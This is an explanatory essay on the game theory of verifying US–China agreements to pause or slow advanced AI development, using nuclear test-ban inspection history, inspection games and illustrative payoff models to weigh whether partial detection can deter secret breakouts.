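# Imperfect monitoring and the value of verifying AI restraint

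## Why restraint depends on what each side can see

In a restraint agreement, states agree to pause, cap or slow the development of more capable AI. Most proposals concern the United States and China. In Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Inspection is needed because each government could gain by secretly continuing development while the other kept its word, and each knows this about the other. How good the inspection has to be is a question in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Arms-control negotiators were arguing about this question decades before anyone proposed applying it to AI.

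### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning all nuclear tests were stuck on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three, and Washington was asking for seven. Both sides had seismographs, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so for some tremors the only way to be sure was to send somebody to look. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should live with, and that neither came from a technical expert.

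The history of the American figure supports this. In 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts would detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). New American data then suggested, wrongly, that tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. In the early 1960s American officials usually spoke of 20 inspections a year, which would have sampled a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, implying about a hundred such events annually. Later they treated eight to ten inspections as enough to deter cheating, then asked for seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work. According to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*,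 an April 1963 press report archived in Papers Past, Britain and the United States were offering a total of about 30 inspections over seven years.

Some of the gap came from confusion. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already offered two to four inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the diplomatic record, Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter. But Khrushchev also regarded anything above three as spying, and he had something to hide. He later wrote, in a passage that Burr and Montford quote, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

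In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three on-site inspections. The treaty that the three nuclear powers signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which the superpowers could monitor from outside each other's territory. It left out underground tests, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspections. Both superpowers went on testing underground routinely.

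American officials had also disagreed among themselves. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have settled for an imperfect system because it would still discourage cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, granted that the American position on inspections carried some risk but thought a world without a treaty was riskier. Who was right depends on what a cheat stands to gain, what it stands to lose, and how likely the loss is.

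### The prisoner's dilemma between two AI powers

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a study of AI pauses by the economist Li Gan, models two states that can each pause or continue developing advanced AI. Each state has four possible payoffs. A state gets T, worth 3.2, if it advances while its rival holds back and never responds. Each state gets C, worth 2.5, if both hold back, and R, worth 1.0, if they race openly. A state that waits while its rival advances gets S, worth 0.6.

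| A state's own payoff | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| State advances | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

In the payoff calculation, survival is worth 1 to each state, and strategic control of whatever follows is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless one advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Active development subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint therefore gives each state 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race gives each 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. A state that advances alone takes all the control and gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, while its rival gets only the value of survival, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gan says that no evidence fixes the 1 and the 4. They make the payoffs usable as a worked example but are not estimates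 of what Washington or Beijing wants.

Any game with the order T > C > R > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The table above doesn't use the usual letters for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses R (reward) for the table's C, and P (punishment) for the table's R.

Now suppose that the states choose once, simultaneously, and that neither learns what the other did in time to react. If the rival holds back, advancing yields 3.2 and holding back yields 2.5. If the rival advances, advancing yields 1.0 and holding back yields 0.6. Advancing strictly dominates holding back, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does, so a state does not need to guess its rival's choice. Both states therefore advance and get 1.0 each, when they would have got 2.5 each if both had held back.

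Confidence in a rival's compliance makes cheating slightly more attractive here. A state that is 90 percent sure its rival is complying gains 0.67 on average by advancing, while one that is only 10 percent sure gains 0.43. Signing a treaty does not change any of the four payoffs. Critics call AI agreements unstable for this reason. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers their objection that each participant would be too tempted to defect for an advantage in the race. It answers that verification lowers the expected value of defecting by making a large secret lead harder to build.

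The temptation depends on what governments believe about the danger. In Gan's formula, T falls below C once the chance of catastrophe from a single secret advance passes 34 percent, with everything else unchanged. A government that believed the risk was that high would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did. It would still want to know what the rival was doing, since racing is still the better response if the rival races. The harder case is when both governments think they could probably get away with a breakout and survive it.

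### Repetition, and how much the future has to count

Two states in a pause must choose repeatedly whether to keep to it, and the mathematician John Nash saw early on that such repetition can sustain cooperation. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. In written comments on the experiment, Nash described a rule now called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good. It is the harshest of the trigger strategies, in which a player cooperates until a signal of violation appears and then retaliates, for a time or permanently. Nash observed that if both players follow grim trigger, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone, provided that the game has no fixed end and the players value future payoffs enough.

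The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives the period after. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*, a survey for engineers (Hoang, Lu and colleagues, 2015), gives a second reading of δ as the probability that the game continues for another round. In an AI agreement, a government may discount the future either because it is impatient or because it expects the agreement to collapse soon.

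Suppose for now that each state sees at once, and without error, what the other has done. A state that complies for ever receives C in every period, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A state that cheats receives T once, and from the next period on it receives R, because its rival has answered. That is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and rearranging gives

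δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is what a state gains in the period when it cheats. The denominator is how far its payoff then drops, when its unanswered advance gives way to an open race. With the payoffs above, the condition is δ ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 0.318. At δ = 0.9, compliance is worth 25 and cheating 12.2. At δ = 0.2, compliance is worth 3.13 and cheating 3.45, so the agreement fails.

The threat behind this is believable in the game because a state whose rival is racing gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. The 0.318 threshold is also low. A government that cares about the next period only a third as much as the present one would still find it worthwhile to comply, so if restraint agreements are hard, ordinary impatience is not the main reason.

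Two assumptions in the derivation are doubtful even if each side can see exactly what the other does. The first is that the game has no known last round. If it had one, both sides would defect in that round because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Foreseeing this, they would also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Taken literally, this argument counts against any pause with a published end date, including Plan A, though the two governments would still have dealings after 2040 and something to lose in them. Flood and Dresher's players also cooperated a good deal, contrary to the argument's prediction. The second assumption, which is more troubling for AI, is that a cheat's rival can still respond in the next period and bring the payoff down to R. If one successful breakout gives a lasting advantage, the rival may have no such chance,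 and its patience is then irrelevant. The formula therefore holds only for violations detected within the response window, the time in which a secret advance can still be answered before it becomes decisive.

### What goes wrong with the signals

The derivation assumed perfect monitoring, in which every player observes every action. No state observes another's data centers that completely. Daley describes a more realistic arrangement, in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud providers keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips, and a jointly governed technical secretariat compares those records with chip inventories and asks for access when something looks wrong. Such an arrangement can fail in several ways.

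A miss is a violation that produces no alarm. For example, if a laboratory trains a forbidden model on chips that never entered the inventory, the secretariat's records will all be in order. The detection probability is the chance that a violation produces an alarm within a stated time, so 70 percent means that three violations in ten go unnoticed for at least that long.

The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a signal of violation appears although the other side has complied. For example, a data center serving a sudden rush of customers may draw power in a pattern that analysts mistake for a large training run. Under grim trigger, one such mistake ends the agreement for good, so this kind of noise does harm even when nobody cheats. Hoang and colleagues call this a perception error and distinguish it from an implementation error, in which a player does the wrong thing unintentionally.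 A laboratory makes an implementation error if it miscounts its computation and drifts over the limit. The alarm is then correct, but it is poor evidence of bad faith.

With the same evidence, analysts can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. If they treat every odd power reading as suspicious, they will miss few violations but often accuse wrongly. Waiting for overwhelming evidence makes false accusations rare but lets more violations through. Seismologists in 1963 faced the same choice with every tremor. Better instruments or a site visit can reduce both errors at once, which is why the number of inspections was worth disputing.

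Delay is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. An annual audit that finds in December a training run begun in February is accurate, but the cheat has already collected T for ten months. If a secret advance runs for k periods before the rival sees it and responds, the condition derived earlier becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.318. Here δᵏ is the weight a government gives to the first payoff after discovery, and it shrinks as slower discovery pushes that payoff further into the future. The discount factor δ must be at least 0.751 when k = 4 and at least 0.909 when k = 12.

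It also matters who receives the signal. Under public monitoring, all parties see the same imperfect signals, as they would if the secretariat sent one report to both capitals. Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), use the example of firms that cannot see one another's output but all see the market price. Under private monitoring, each party sees only its own signals and cannot be sure what the other has seen. An intercepted message about a hidden Chinese cluster, known only to American intelligence, is a private signal. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the difficulty of such games to this lack of common information. Gan's model avoids the difficulty by assuming that every finding is public and true, so a violation can be missed or found late, but an innocent state is never accused.

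### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is the collection of signals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States and Russia do most of their nuclear arms control monitoring with their own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, and use data exchanges and on-site inspections to confirm the results. The Congressional Research Service defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying. For example, recording a seismograph trace from Central Asia is monitoring, while concluding that a bomb caused it is part of verification. American governments have in the past called a treaty effectively verifiable if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, a standard that tolerates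 small violations.

Enforcement is what the injured state does after it detects a violation. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. A year later Iklé posed this as a question, which Roberts quotes in the title of *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* The payoffs show the same thing. If a rival sees every violation but does nothing, the cheat collects 3.2 in each period instead of 2.5, so even perfect monitoring does not deter cheating.

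People who accept all this still disagree about how much verification is enough. Some think a moderate chance of detection is enough, because a state will be deterred if it expects cheating to leave it worse off on average. Pessimists think no achievable verification is good enough when a single undetected breakout could decide the contest. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work is the source of the first warning in Daley's essay, see inspection itself as the obstacle, because access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to an adversary. Others think states can rely largely on their own satellites, intercepts and spies, and need little or no access from the other side.

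## The view that partial detection is enough to deter

A government that breaks a restraint agreement gets its breakout if the rival doesn't notice in time, but otherwise both states end up racing. People who think partial detection is enough argue that it deters a violation as long as this gamble is worth less to the government than compliance, which can be true even when most violations would go unnoticed. Christian Herter was willing to accept an imperfect test-ban system for the same reason.

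### The detection threshold

Let q be the probability that the rival detects a secret advance within the response window. A state that cheats receives R with probability q and T with probability 1 − q. A state that complies receives C. Complying is at least as good when

C ≥ (1 − q)T + qR,

which rearranges to

q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the running payoffs, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. At a detection probability of 20 percent, cheating is worth 2.76 on average, compared with 2.5 for compliance. At 50 percent, the value of cheating falls to 2.1. The threshold equals the minimum discount factor for repeated play, 0.318, because the two calculations have the same form, with the detection probability replacing the discount factor as the weight on R.

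Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition from a model of treaty verification. The state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, both relative to complying. It complies if the probability of non-detection is below 1/(1 + d/b). In the running example, d is T − C, or 0.7, and b is C − R, or 1.5, so the state complies if a violation would go undetected less than 68 percent of the time.

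Since only the ratio of d to b matters, harsher punishment can make up for weaker detection. If sanctions lowered a discovered cheat's payoff from 1.0 to 0.5, the threshold would fall from 32 to 26 percent. A larger prize raises the threshold, to 50 percent if T rises from 3.2 to 4.0. Avenhaus also models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where a passenger who cares only about money will pay if the chance of a check is at least the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, inspectors need to check only one passenger in twenty. No court can fine the United States or China on that scale. In the running example, the penalty for discovery is the race itself, which also hurts the state that imposes it.

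Each state has its own threshold, because states differ in what they would gain and lose. Administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, once wanted to use a single detection probability for states with different incentives. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) recalls that the American statistician Carl Bennett responded that the administrators wanted a technical solution to a political problem.

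### Thirty-two sites out of a hundred

The IAEA's stated aim is to deter the diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection", and much of its work is sampling. Suppose that a state has declared 100 sites and would hide a violation at one of them, and that inspectors visit n sites chosen uniformly at random. Their chance of visiting the site with the violation is n/100. To reach a 31.8 percent chance, they must visit 32 of the 100 sites.

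Avenhaus and Krieger apply this rule to stores of spent reactor fuel in Europe. A store holds 80 to 190 sealed casks, and a single cask contains enough plutonium for several bombs, so inspectors want to find even one broken seal. Checking a seal takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit leaves two or three hours for checking seals. Inspectors would need two hours and forty minutes to check 32 seals and more than eight hours to check 100.

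The number of visits needed depends on how reliably a visit exposes a violation and how many sites the violation requires. If an inspection exposes a violation only 80 percent of the time, inspectors need 40 visits to achieve the same deterrence. If the forbidden work has to run at two sites at once, 18 visits are enough, because finding either site exposes it.

A site missing from the declaration cannot be sampled, so a sampling rate of 32 percent deters only if the declaration is nearly complete. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection.

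### Why inspectors randomise

The rate also means little if the state can guess which 32 sites inspectors will choose. Inspection games model how to allocate scarce inspections against an opponent who is trying to predict them. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) stress that the inspected party can manipulate the evidence as well as its own conduct, which distinguishes the problem from ordinary quality control.

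The first problem of this kind came from arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should use them on a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over such a quota. Suppose that a hundred tremors a year stayed unidentified and that inspectors chose among them at random. The seven inspections that the United States wanted would then have had a 7 percent chance of reaching the site of one secret test. By Avenhaus's condition, that deters a government only if the harm from exposure is at least 13 times the gain from the test. With Khrushchev's three inspections, the harm would have to be at least 32 times the gain. Inspectors would have used seismic evidence to choose the more suspicious tremors, so the real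 odds were probably better.

A small example shows why the inspector has to inspect at random times. There are two months and one inspection, and the inspected state would like to cheat once. The state gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if it is caught. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the state cheats in the other. But if the inspector comes in the first month with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the second, the state's expected gain is 1/3 whether it cheats at once or waits and cheats only if the inspection has been used.

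The state randomises too. If it were certain to comply in the first month, the inspector would save the visit for the second, and the state would then want to cheat in the first. Suppose the inspector loses 1 if cheating goes unnoticed and 0.5 if it is caught, because the treaty has still failed. In equilibrium the state cheats in the first month with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is also 2/3.

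In 1966 the game theorist Michael Maschler found that the inspector can do better by announcing the random plan and committing to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) extends the result to a state that may cheat several times. The inspector publishes the odds and leaves each decision to a roulette wheel or some other device that the state can check. The odds of a visit in the first month are still 1/3, but the inspector can no longer save the visit because the state seems to be behaving. The state is now certain to comply in the first month. Its indifference at those odds would not guarantee this, but the inspector could secure compliance by raising them slightly above 1/3. The inspector's expected loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the state is no worse off.

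The remaining loss comes from the one case in three in which the wheel assigns the inspection to the first month, leaving the state free to cheat in the second. In von Stengel's general result, the state complies while any inspections remain and cheats once they run out. This is a weakness of annual quotas of the kind Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated over. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set the average frequency of inspections and let a public random device choose the dates. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, use announced procedures to secure compliance even where false alarms are possible.

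Checks that only look random deter less than their frequency suggests. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in about half of what they cost, although in the equilibrium of Avenhaus's model the fines should have covered the cost. Avenhaus attributes part of the shortfall to habitual fare dodgers who recognised the inspectors before they started checking tickets.

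Inspectors often don't need to know a state's payoffs to choose a good plan, which is useful when nobody can say what an AI breakout is worth. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, an audit at the end of the year exposes any violation, and inspectors may add one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. If they choose among those dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, no violation lasts more than 1.83 quarters on average. A violation could last two quarters if the visit were fixed at midyear, and four if there were no visit. The state complies if the harm it suffers from discovery is more than 1.83 times its gain from a quarter of cheating. The plan is the best one against a state determined to cheat, and it also deters any state that a single visit can deter.

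Officials have complained that such models treat every treaty partner as a suspect. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that complying is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

### Gan's agreement game

Sampling rules don't specify how long the inspectors have or who pays them. Gan includes both in a game covering one review block, the decisions that follow a single public review date.

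The leading state proposes a monitoring intensity m, the expected number of findings per month if a state is secretly advancing. If the other state refuses, an open race follows, worth 1.0 to each. If it accepts, each state immediately loses 27m, and then both simultaneously decide whether to pause or secretly advance. If only one advances, findings arrive at random at the rate m. If a finding arrives within the response window of w months, the other state can restart its own program, which gives both states R, or keep waiting. If it keeps waiting, or if no finding arrives in time, the advancing state gets T and the other gets S.

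When findings arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in w months is exp(−mw). The detection probability q is therefore 1 − exp(−mw). Putting this into the threshold condition gives

exp(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R),

and taking logarithms gives the deterrence bound,

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w.

The cost of monitoring doesn't affect the states' decision whether to cheat because they have already paid it by then. The logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.383/12, or 0.0319, findings a month. Monitoring at this intensity deters cheating even though it would take 31 months on average to produce a finding, well over twice the window.

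Both states must also want to sign, so compliance minus the cost of monitoring has to be worth at least as much as the race. This means C − 27m ≥ R, so m can be at most (C − R)/27, or 0.0556. The required 0.0319 is below this participation bound, so an agreement is possible. Monitoring costs each state 0.86, which is 57 percent of what it gains by cooperating.

That leaves a little slack. If the cost per unit of monitoring rose from 27 to above 47, no intensity high enough to deter would be cheap enough to accept. Shortening the window from 12 months to six would double the required intensity to 0.0638, which is also above the acceptable maximum, and Gan expects the window to shrink during a pause as computing power grows. If the two states have different payoffs, the one with the stronger temptation sets the minimum intensity and the one with less to gain from cooperating sets the maximum.

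The payoffs, the cost of 27 and the 32 percent threshold are all illustrative. The model has no false alarms, and it favors the agreement by assuming that a finding in the eleventh month restores the wronged state's position as fully as one in the first. It also assumes that no catastrophe can happen before the block ends. Allowing for a catastrophe, or for governments that discount the future, would require more monitoring, because a late finding would then hurt the cheat less. By contrast, Gan notes that regular renewals could make cooperation easier, because the states would have future agreements to lose.

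### Whether the threat to restart is believable

This assumes that the wronged state restarts after a finding. It has already paid for the monitoring, so it compares R with S, and with the running payoffs it restarts, as in the repeated game. Restarting recovers a half share of strategic control, worth 2, and the state has a 60 percent chance of surviving to use it, so the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development spending and raises the risk of losing survival, worth 1, by 20 percentage points, so the expected loss is 0.8.

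If everything else stays the same, waiting becomes the better response to cheating once the chance that a race ends in catastrophe passes 53 percent. The running example puts that chance at 40 percent. Above the threshold, even perfect monitoring will not deter a state that knows its rival would wait. Gan also runs the game with the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At first, the leading state would rather keep waiting than race in response to a breakout. Its threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research done during the pause has made a race more survivable. A government convinced that racing would be fatal therefore has the strongest reason to want an agreement, but the least believable threat for enforcing it.

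### Deterrence without assurance

The detection threshold depends on T, C and R but not S, so the harm a successful breakout would do to the state that kept its word doesn't affect how much monitoring is needed to deter cheating. If S were −50 instead of 0.6, the threshold would still be 32 percent. A government worried about its own survival will also want to know how often an attempted breakout would succeed, which at Gan's threshold is 68 percent of the time.

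Keeping that chance below some tolerated level β requires m ≥ ln(1/β)/w. With a 12-month window and the running payoffs, the cost rises quickly.

| Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds | Findings needed per month | Monitoring bill for each state | Payoff from complying, after the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (deterrence threshold) | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 51% (most the states would pay for) | 0.056 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
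| 20% | 0.134 | 3.62 | −1.12 |
| 5% | 0.250 | 6.74 | −4.24 |

To keep the chance of a successful breakout at or below 5 percent, a state needs about 0.25 findings a month, 4.5 times as many as the parties would pay for. They would pay for that many only if the unit cost fell from 27 to about 6. If they bought as many findings as they were willing to pay for at 27 each, a breakout would still succeed about half the time.

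Defenders of partial detection can answer that the 68 percent chance of success applies only if the rival attempts a breakout. A rival that prefers compliance will not attempt one, so more reliable detection would add nothing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, monitoring need never be perfect. But this argument depends on judging the rival's payoffs correctly. If there is one chance in ten that the rival is reckless, or values a breakout far more than the monitoring government supposes, monitoring at the threshold leaves about a 7 percent chance that it breaks out and succeeds.

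Doubt about the rival also weakens deterrence. Baker argues that weak monitoring deters less, makes a violator harder to stop, and gives each state more reason to cheat first in case the other does. Gan's game supports the last point, because both states cheating remains an equilibrium after they have signed. At the threshold, a state gains as much from complying as from cheating if its rival is honest, so even slight suspicion of the rival makes cheating the better choice.

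The case for partial detection is much stronger when the detection probability is 38 percent than when it is 32. The probability reaches 38 percent at 0.04 findings a month, and with Gan's payoffs a state then does better to comply than to cheat unless it thinks its rival is more than 36 percent likely to cheat. However, the bill is then 1.08, and a state that puts that likelihood above 24 percent would do better to refuse the agreement and race.

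Nuclear verification has often aimed for more than partial detection. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, and those systems caught the few known attempts at serious violations, though this record would not include cheating that nobody discovered. All the strongest systems also grew out of weaker ones, which is a reason to sign an agreement before monitoring is as good as a government would like.

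Soviet diplomats made a similar argument in the test-ban talks of the late 1950s. Their ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the Americans to people quarrelling over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sees real advantages in the Soviet position, because an endless search for perfect verification means losing the agreement. It adds that officials who did not want any agreement have sometimes used demands for better verification as cover. The comparison fits best when a failed agreement leaves both sides where they started. But in Gan's payoffs, a state that keeps complying while the other side successfully breaks out gets 0.6, less than the 1.0 it would have had by racing from the beginning, and nobody knows whether the real difference would be that small.

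## The view that no achievable verification is enough

Pessimists think the real difference would be enormous, because the first state to build superintelligence could end the contest for good. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes, writes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Ash also thinks any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, develops the view in more detail. It argues that a pause could hold only if the game between the states continued indefinitely, each could verify the other's compliance, pausing were a rational choice, and uncertainty favored caution. It then argues that none of these conditions is met. Its author takes the risk of extinction seriously but still concludes that no self-preserving state could choose to pause.

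### When there is no later round

No state can launch a nuclear attack secretly, and the victim can retaliate within minutes. The essay argues that superintelligence is different because a state might pass a certain level of capability and be out of reach before anyone noticed. Above that level, its AI would improve faster than rivals could follow, until they gave up. The contest would have entered what mathematicians call an absorbing state, a condition that a process can enter but never leave, and threats of retaliation would no longer deter anyone.

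Cooperation suffers most when both states know which round will be last, because each expects the other to defect in that round and so has no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. An ending at an unknown date is much less harmful. If each period carries a chance h that the game ends for reasons outside the two states' control, the effective discount factor is δ(1 − h). At δ = 0.9 and h = 10 percent, it is 0.81, far above the 0.318 that the running payoffs require. Cooperation would fail only if h passed 65 percent.

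The essay sets a stricter test, based on the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. It claims that the theorem requires a positive probability that the game never ends. This is wrong, because a game with a constant 10 percent chance of ending each round is certain to end eventually, yet cooperation is still an equilibrium. In a footnote, the author accepts that the theorem allows for endings imposed from outside, but argues that this ending is different because a player chooses it in order to win.

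The same footnote suggests that the chance of an ending will probably not fall, and may rise, as computing power grows and more actors join the race. A rising chance could make the backward argument apply again. If both governments could foresee a year after which h would stay above 65 percent, cooperation would fail from then on, and that year would work like a known last round.

The harder case is the one in the footnote, where one act of cheating settles the outcome permanently. Suppose a secret advance either triggers an alarm at once, after which both states race for ever, or succeeds and gives the cheating state a payoff of T in every later period. Complying gives a payoff of C for ever. Since all the payoffs are permanent, the discount factor cancels out, and complying is better only if the probability of detection is at least 32 percent, the threshold for a single gamble.

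However, the calculation also shows that the last-round argument rules out only punishments that would come after the last round. Gan's game covers one review block with no future, and the states can still cooperate in it because the wronged state restarts its program before the cheat has won. If detection within the response window is likely enough, complying is an equilibrium even in the last block, so backward induction has no final betrayal to start from.

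### Evidence that fits both stories

The essay argues that monitoring could never give the two sides the information they need. It describes "splice programs", research that looks exactly like permitted work until it crosses the decisive level. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a state is cheating than if it is complying, and it stays close to 1 if both would produce nearly the same records. A government that puts the chance of cheating at 10 percent would raise it to only 11 percent after seeing evidence with a ratio of 1.1, but to 53 percent if the ratio were 10. Secret nuclear programs leak evidence that builds up over time, but according to the essay, a secret AI program would leak almost none.

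For support, it relies on *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a paper by the same author on a different question, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. That paper argues that another year without a disaster fits a theory that predicts doom as well as one that predicts safety, so the data never lead the two camps to agree. This is plausible for an event with no precedent and a disputed mechanism, but whether a rival is running a forbidden cluster today depends on chips, electricity and staff that already exist. The paper accepts that people can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike, because they agree on how orbits work. For AI, its best suggestion is that the camps agree in advance on precursors to watch for, which is very similar to what a treaty that limits chips and declared training runs does.

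A commenter on the pause essay proposed a simple if painful method of verification, in which nobody builds very advanced chip factories or giant data centers. The author granted that such limits are much easier to check than limits on software, but replied that the decisive threshold is one of capability, which a cheat might cross on permitted hardware through a breakthrough in methods. This shifts the dispute from whether verification is possible in principle to how far a state could get through research that leaves little physical trace.

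### Choosing by regret

The other two conditions concern how a state should decide when it can't estimate the odds. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* uses minimax regret, the rule of choosing the action whose worst regret is smallest. An action's regret is the difference between what it yields and what the best action would have yielded in the same circumstances. The worst regret from pausing comes when a rival breaks out and permanently subordinates the pausing state. The essay treats this regret as very large because sole possession of superintelligence is worth so much. The worst regret from cheating comes when the rival discovers it and responds with sanctions or a military strike, which the essay treats as a bounded loss. A state following this rule should therefore cheat even if it knows none of the probabilities. Uncertainty also favors cheating, since pausing would be safe only if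 the state were almost sure that its rival was complying.

With the running payoffs, minimax regret leads to the opposite choice. A state may know that its rival is complying but have no idea whether its own cheating would be detected. Its worst regret is the 0.7 it could have gained if it complies, compared with the 1.5 it loses on discovery if it cheats. Complying therefore minimizes its worst regret until T passes 4.0. The required detection probability reaches 50 percent at that same point, so using minimax regret in this setting is equivalent to assuming a 50 percent chance of detection.

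The essay's comparison also leaves out any catastrophe that the cheat itself causes. In Gan's formula, a state that held back when it could safely have won alone gets 2.8 instead of 4.2, a regret of 1.4. A state that advanced and caused a catastrophe that restraint would have avoided gets −0.8 instead of 2.8, a regret of 3.6. The second regret remains larger even if strategic control is worth more, because the catastrophe also destroys the half share of control that a restrained state would have kept. So minimax regret can favor caution as easily as recklessness, depending on which disasters one counts. The author adds in a note that the argument could be contestable if nuclear war were among the outcomes.

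### How the size of the prize raises the bar

*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy is Wrong*, first posted by the same author in March 2025, treats the prize as potentially infinite. Any chance of an infinite prize outweighs any finite penalty, so only certain detection would deter violations. The author has since called this a mistake, but a large finite prize has nearly the same effect. The table keeps C at 2.5 and R at 1.0, and uses Gan's 12-month response window.

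| Payoff from an unanswered advance (T) | Detection probability needed | Findings needed per month | Highest cost per unit of monitoring that the parties would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 0.03 | 47 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.15 | 10 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.35 | 4.3 |

Optimists can point out that the required monitoring, shown in the third column, grows slowly with the prize, T. It depends on the logarithm of T, so it only a little more than doubles when T goes from 10 to 100, and each further tenfold increase adds about 0.19 findings a month. But the gain from cooperating stays at 1.5 throughout, and the parties won't pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's illustrative cost of 27 per unit, monitoring would cost each state 4.0 when T is 10 and 9.4 when T is 100.

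The logarithm also depends on every secret program eventually leaving a detectable trace. If one program in twenty leaves no trace, the chance of detection can't exceed 95 percent, and no amount of spending on monitoring will deter a state whose T is above 31.

The pessimists' figures also have a weakness, because they keep C and R fixed while T grows. In Gan's formula, two states that both hold back, or both race, split control of what follows, so if control becomes more valuable, C and R rise along with T. If T rises to 10 this way, the required detection probability is 57 percent. At T = 100 it is 69 percent, and it never passes 70. The gain from cooperating also grows, enough to cover the monitoring even at 27 per unit. The requirement reaches 98.5 percent only if a lone cheat can win the prize but it is worth almost nothing extra to states that share it or compete for it openly. That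 would be strange, since an open race normally gives each side some chance of winning.

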